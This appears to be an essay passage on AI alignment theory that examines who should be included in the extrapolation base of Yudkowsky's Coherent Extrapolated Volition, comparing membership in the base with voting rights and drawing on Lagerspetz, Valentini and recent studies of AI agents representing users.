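People who never take a bus could ask the city for a vote on the timetable, or they could ask to be added to the AI's base. Suppose one of them, Ingrid, gets a vote. She can support the plan, oppose it, spoil her ballot or stay at home, and she will know which she did. If the city adds her to the base instead, she doesn't have to do anything, because the AI works out what she would want and gives the answer some weight, possibly without her knowing it is happening.

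### Can a model take part on someone's behalf?

Lagerspetz contrasts the all-affected principle, which gives people a right to participate, with Habermas's test, which a norm can pass without anyone having done anything. CEV is closer to Habermas's test, but it depends on what people *would* want, which is narrower than what they could accept. Ingrid could accept many timetables after a reasonable discussion, but she might prefer only one of them.

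Lagerspetz also considers spokespeople for future generations. They may improve a decision, but he says representation counts as participation only if the people represented can authorize their representatives. Ingrid did not appoint her model and cannot dismiss it. Her complaint is that nobody actually asked her. Saying that she *would* have appointed the model if she had known how well it would serve her does not answer this complaint, because it defends one hypothetical with another.

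*Cognitive Digital Twins* (2026) describes a clinic that tests treatments on a model of a patient, Diego, before treating him. This could spare him some harmful trial and error, but if the model predicts that he would accept a treatment plan, the clinic may stop asking him. In another of the paper's scenarios, employers simulate whether a worker would join a union. An employer who did this to prevent a union would study the worker's wishes closely in order to defeat them. Modeling people therefore includes them only if the result counts in their favor.

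*We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (2026) argues that people should help design a simulation of their community and choose what it measures, not just comment on the results. CEV is similarly supposed to extrapolate people in the way they would wish, but the AI would also infer that wish from its model of them.

Current AI models are not very reliable stand-ins for the people they represent. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys et al., 2026) describes a website where AI agents debate on behalf of their users. Each agent interviews its user, keeps notes, and can then join other debates by itself. Opinions that agents wrote from their notes were more alike than those they wrote after interviewing the user about the topic (average similarity 0.745 versus 0.649). In one debate, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same words. Longer notes did not make the opinions more distinctive. These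 results suggest that the language models' tendencies were partly replacing the users' views, but the comparison included only 33 interview-based opinions, and similar opinions can still be faithful to what users think.

Models may also represent some people better than others. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) found that language models predicted preferences more accurately for participants who described themselves as younger, liberal and more educated. Two people could have equal weight in a base even if the AI predicted one person's wishes accurately and the other's poorly. A superintelligence would presumably predict much better, but nobody could tell from the weight given to each person whether it predicted everyone's wishes equally well. As *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) points out, voting makes people's equality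 visible, and voters decide for themselves how to express their preferences as a vote.

Yudkowsky wrote that he would enjoy knowing his own choices had played a part in CEV, because it would give him a sense of participation, but he guessed that CEV could work without this. He may be right if the aim is only to help people, but not if it is also to give them some control over what rules them. Builders can count people in an AI's target much more easily than a state can organize a vote, but being counted gives people less control than voting does.

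### Do ignorance and numbers still matter?

States have often denied people the vote on the ground that they were unfit. This argument is much weaker against counting people in an AI's target, because extrapolation is supposed to supply the knowledge they lack. Yudkowsky argued similarly against giving wiser and kinder people more weight. He reasoned that if even the best people are not good enough as they are, the AI will have to extrapolate them too, and then it might as well extrapolate everyone.

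Ignorance could still reduce a person's influence. Under Yudkowsky's original rules, a volition has less influence the further it is from the actual person, especially if it favors doing something rather than preventing something. In one version of his story, Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI. He would need years of education to form a view on how to design one, whereas a computer scientist might need a week. If both would eventually want the same design, the scientist's wish could count for more. The rule is reasonable because long extrapolations are less reliable, but it would work like an education test if the programmers kept it.

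Yudkowsky argued that nothing in a six-month-old's mind aims at becoming an adult human, and that the expectation that it will become one comes from its genes and its parents. If the AI extrapolated the infant's volition alone, it might produce a very capable mind that had never grown up. He preferred to base infants' development on humanity's combined volitions, though he admitted that future people might condemn him for it. An infant in the base would have a weight, but other people would help decide what that weight supported.

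Adding people is also easier when they don't have to deliberate. Low and colleagues note that citizens' assemblies are slow and expensive and can involve only a small part of the population. An AI that consults models of people could include another billion without a longer deliberation. But Yudkowsky thought it might not need to model everyone in detail, and might instead conclude with 99% confidence that between 78% and 82% of people would agree to something. Among eight billion people, that range spans 320 million, so the AI could leave out a tribe of a hundred without noticeably changing the estimate. The omission would matter far more in a decision about the tribe's forest than in one about whether to cure malaria.

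### How can a few people outweigh many?

If five vegans and 60 people who mildly favor factory farming vote on it, the vegans lose 60 to 5. They might win if the same 65 people were instead the base for an AI's target. Arbital refers to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "parliamentary model", in which each party has limited influence but can use much of it on the decisions that matter most to it. Bostrom proposed the model for weighing ethical theories against one another, but it can also be applied to people.

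Suppose 100 people each have 100 points to spend on 100 decisions. Sixty of them mildly favor factory farming and put 1 point each on keeping it, five are vegans who put 20 points each on ending it, and the other 35 spend nothing on the question. The vegans win by 100 to 60 and still have 80 points each for other decisions.

Yudkowsky's original rules favor prevention over action, which might help the vegans further. If some of the 60 also disliked cruelty but preferred not to think about the farms, the AI would give their muddled preference less weight. Arbital concludes that vegans should not need to seize control of the AI to protect animals.

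But five people who wanted to torture heretics could concentrate their points in the same way. Thomas Cederborg suggests a remedy in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*. The AI would count a preference about Steve only if the preference expressed concern for his well-being or if he would approve of counting it. This would stop most fanatics, though the AI would still need to decide how to treat the preferences of those who sincerely believed that torture would save Steve's soul. Cederborg proposes the rule for people in the base, so it would not protect Steve if he were outside the base.

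Leaving five vegans out of an electorate rarely changes the result, but leaving them out of this base changes the count from 100–60 in their favor to 60–0 against them. A small group with unusual wishes can therefore lose more by being left out of a base than by being denied a vote. For the same reason, mistakenly including a dangerous group in a base can do more harm than giving it the vote.

A drawback of giving everyone the same number of points is that someone who cares about very little gets as much influence as someone who cares about a great deal. An AI that tried to measure how strongly people felt would not be fooled by exaggeration, but it would need a way to compare one person's feelings with another's. People have misused such comparisons. Lagerspetz reports that Swedish and Finnish local elections once gave people between 1 and 100 votes according to the tax they paid, and that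 people defended systems like this partly by claiming that richer people had more at stake. He agrees with the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron that people accept simple majority rule because a subtler method would reopen the disputes they were trying to settle.

An election usually produces a winner, while CEV is supposed to act only where people's volitions cohere. Yudkowsky expected more coherence than present politics suggests, partly because hatreds oppose one another while goodwill adds up. For example, Catholics and Protestants in Belfast who hate each other have conflicting wishes, but the wishes of people who love both groups, as Gandhi would have, reinforce one another.

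This works only if both sides are in the base. Suppose 40 people in group A want to harm group B, 40 people in group B want to harm group A, and 20 others want nobody harmed. All of them feel equally strongly.

| Who is in the base | For harming B | Against harming B |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 people | 40 | 60 |
| Group A and the 20 others | 40 | 20 |

Everyone holds the same views in both rows. CEV might require a larger margin than 40 to 20 before harming anyone, but removing B eliminates two-thirds of the opposition.

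### Is it enough if the people inside care about you?

If group B is outside the base, its members depend on the 20 people who want nobody harmed. This is *proxy inclusion*, in which outsiders have influence only through insiders who care about them.

The vegans in the earlier example are proxies for farm animals, and had to use a fifth of their influence to protect the animals. If the animals had their own weight, the vegans could have used that influence for something else. In the Arbital entry, Yudkowsky replies that the programmers have no particular reason to listen to people who care about animals rather than to Alice, who may not. He thinks a strongly motivated minority could protect the animals anyway, so the dispute is about whose influence should be used to do it. If the programmers built that protection into the AI, the minority would get what it wanted without having to bargain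 with everyone else.

This reply works well if protecting animals is only something some people want, but less well if animals have a claim of their own. Suppose a base includes every Swede and no Danes, and Ingrid, a Swede, is married to a Dane. She can protect him by using a fifth of her influence, while Swedes married to other Swedes keep all of theirs. Most people would say she was giving up influence to get her husband something he was already owed. Yudkowsky would not exclude the Danes, because he wants every living human in the base. But his argument about who should give up influence to protect those outside the base would apply equally to Danes and animals, so it cannot show which of the two should be left out.

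People have used proxy inclusion to deny others the vote. In 1820 the Scottish philosopher James Mill argued that nearly all women did not need a vote because their fathers' or husbands' interests included theirs. A woman with a kind husband might have been well protected, but she had no protection of her own if he stopped being kind. Lagerspetz similarly objects to Goodin's claim that over-inclusion is harmless, arguing that it makes a minority's ability to govern itself depend on the majority's "contingent preferences".

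Even lasting kindness can go wrong. People who care about an uncontacted tribe might want to bring it medicine and schools, while the tribe might want to be left alone. If only the outsiders' wishes count, the AI will act on their idea of what is good for the tribe. If the tribe is in the base, its objection has some weight.

Proxy inclusion is easier to defend for creatures that have no view about how their lives should go. A chicken might gain more from a well-informed advocate than from an AI trying to work out what a much wiser chicken would want. An AI might also act on people's considered concern more reliably than a husband acts on affection for his wife, but if that concern were weak, the AI would reflect its weakness just as reliably.

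### What if nobody can correct a mistake?

Voters who elect a bad government can usually replace it a few years later, which gives its supporters time to change their minds and the people it neglected time to find allies. Lagerspetz observes that no democratic state in the twentieth century peacefully returned to a less inclusive or less equal franchise, so most peaceful corrections to the franchise have extended it to more people.

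Yudkowsky let the programmers keep an off switch at first, but he thought they must eventually set the AI irrevocably in motion and have no special role after that. Corrections would then have to come through people's volitions. He wrote that "if we predictably scream later, the rules change now", so people would not have to wait for the next election.

But the AI has to predict the scream correctly. If it wrongly thinks Ingrid will welcome the new timetable, the same misunderstanding may lead it to predict that she won't complain. An election catches this kind of mistake because Ingrid herself votes.

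*Habermolt* has a small version of the problem. Its users can edit or withdraw whatever their agents write, which a person in an extrapolation base might not be able to do. Each week, the site also emails each user the action by her agent that an AI model rates as most likely to misrepresent her. The model compares the action with the agent's notes, so if the notes are wrong, it may not flag an opinion that follows them closely. The user can still find the mistake by reading the opinion herself.

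Yudkowsky expected CEV to eventually give way to direct voting, once people were wise enough for their decisions to match their volitions. Voting would restore an independent check, but the AI would first have to judge that people were ready. If it had misunderstood them, it might also misjudge their readiness.

Mistakes about membership are especially hard to correct because people left out of the base may lose the leverage that helped excluded people win the vote. An error that may be tolerable for one election could last for centuries under a superintelligence. Including the right people at the start becomes more urgent the more permanent the AI's target is likely to be.

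### Why include anyone?

If a place in the base differs from a vote, some arguments for giving people votes may not support including them in the base. Even for votes, the political philosopher Laura Valentini argues in *Who Should Decide?* that no single principle determines who should have one, because several values justify democracy. The values that matter vary from decision to decision, so the right group of decision makers varies too.

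Valentini separates the question of *who* should decide from *how* they should decide and *what* they should choose. Marc should choose which charity to give his money to because the money is his. A university teacher should write the exam for their course because that is likely to produce a fair test. The first answer depends on Marc's autonomy and the second on getting a good result. The students have a lot at stake in the exam, which affects how the teacher should write it but does not entitle them to choose the questions. She thinks the all-affected principle is often more helpful in answering the "how" question.

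Her main evidence is her own reaction to two votes in 2016. She was an Italian citizen living in Britain and felt more wronged by having no vote in the Brexit referendum than by having none in the US presidential election. She thinks the American election probably mattered more to her, since she could escape Brexit by moving, and eventually did. American law also applied to her in some ways, as British law did. She felt closer to Britain, but she had not minded having no vote in its general elections.

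Valentini suggests two explanations. First, Britain could easily have let long-term EU residents vote in the referendum, while the United States could not practically have included everyone its president affects. Second, she had moved to Britain on the understanding that she would have the rights of an EU citizen, and now others were changing the terms without her. She grants that the second explanation is disputable, because every member state had a right to leave the EU.

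The example shows that people care about more than their stakes, but it weakens the all-affected principle less than she suggests. If including the whole world in an American election is impractical, the United States may be excused from doing so, but foreigners could still have a claim to be included. Arrhenius holds that an ideal can be correct even when nobody can put it into practice. Many Europeans in Britain also had more to lose than she did, because they could not move as easily.

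Valentini does not discuss AI, but both of her explanations seem to favor a wide base for a superintelligence. Its builders could include everyone without organizing a worldwide election, so they would not have the excuse the United States had. They would also be changing the terms of life for everyone without asking them.

Her distinction also raises a doubt about comparing an extrapolation base to an electorate. The programmers who design CEV decide whose volitions it will extrapolate and how. The people in the base influence how the AI acts, but they do not decide anything. In this respect they are more like the students, whose interests the teacher should consider, than like the teacher. If so, the all-affected principle may suit an extrapolation base better than it suits an electorate, but joining the base would not give anyone a say in whether to build the AI.

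We can apply Valentini's approach by asking what purpose including people serves. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* separates reasons that depend on results from reasons that do not, but even reasons of the same kind can favor different bases for inclusion.

| Reason for including people | Whom it favors | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Fair power | Everyone the AI could affect or rule | A fair share of influence, and perhaps some real control |
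| Legitimacy | Everyone who would have to accept the AI's authority | A procedure they can understand and agree to |
| Accuracy | Anyone who would help the AI find the right answer | Good judgment and a variety of views |
| Peace | Anyone who could stop the project or fight over it | Enough influence to make fighting pointless |

Whether an AI's target should count a woman in an uncontacted tribe as much as a general who could bomb the data center depends on why people are being counted. If the aim is to use power fairly, she should count as much as he does, since the AI could do as much to her. If the aim is peace, the builders have a reason to give him extra weight and no reason to include her. If they want legitimacy, counting her is not enough, because she can neither understand the procedure nor agree to it. If they want accuracy, they should include her if she would notice something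 that others would miss. Equal weights for everyone might be a good compromise, but only fairness clearly requires counting her equally with the general.

### When would a handful of people be enough?

On the accuracy view, we include people because doing so helps us find out what is right or good, much as a doctor might ask for a second opinion, so nobody is entitled to be included for her own sake. Democracy does not guarantee accuracy. *Position* points out that majorities have often endorsed discriminatory norms, so a legitimate procedure can still give bad results.

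How many people the AI needs to consult depends on how far people's extrapolated volitions converge. Suppose that 95% of humanity, once extrapolated, would give the right answer to some question. If the AI consults three people at random and follows the majority, it will be right about 99.3% of the time. If only 55% would give the right answer, the majority of three will be right about 57% of the time, and the AI would need to consult many more people to be confident. If everyone would give the right answer, the AI needs to consult only one person, and it makes no difference which. On this view, membership matters much less when convergence is strong.

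People can also converge on a mistake. If all humans share some bias that extrapolation doesn't remove, an AI could consult all eight billion of them without correcting it. It might learn more from a different kind of mind than from another billion people. The same worry applies, less severely, to a base of similar people, because their agreement may come from what they have in common.

What people converge on also matters. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, which summarizes an essay by Fin Moorhouse and Will MacAskill, examines whether moral convergence will be widespread, accurate and motivating. People might all come to know what is right and still not want to do it. CEV acts on what people would want, so an AI with a base of selfish people could still do the wrong thing.

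Who is included in the base may affect the result even if everyone has the same kind of wish. Suppose every parent would want the AI to save her own child first. A base of Swedish parents would favor Swedish children, and a base of Danish parents would favor Danish ones. Membership stops affecting the result only if people would want the same *outcome*, whoever they are.

Moorhouse and MacAskill ask how much groups with different moral views could achieve through compromise and trade if their idealized values agreed only partly. Being counted in the AI's target would matter more in that case, since people left out might have nothing to trade.

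Even if everyone's idealized values converged completely, some people would still care about who was included, for reasons other than the outcome. A woman without a vote can object to her exclusion even when her favorite candidate wins by a landslide. People who want to prevent conflict would also have to settle membership before the AI extrapolated anyone's values. Two governments might go to war over whose citizens to include, even if the AI would have done the same thing either way, because neither could know this in advance.
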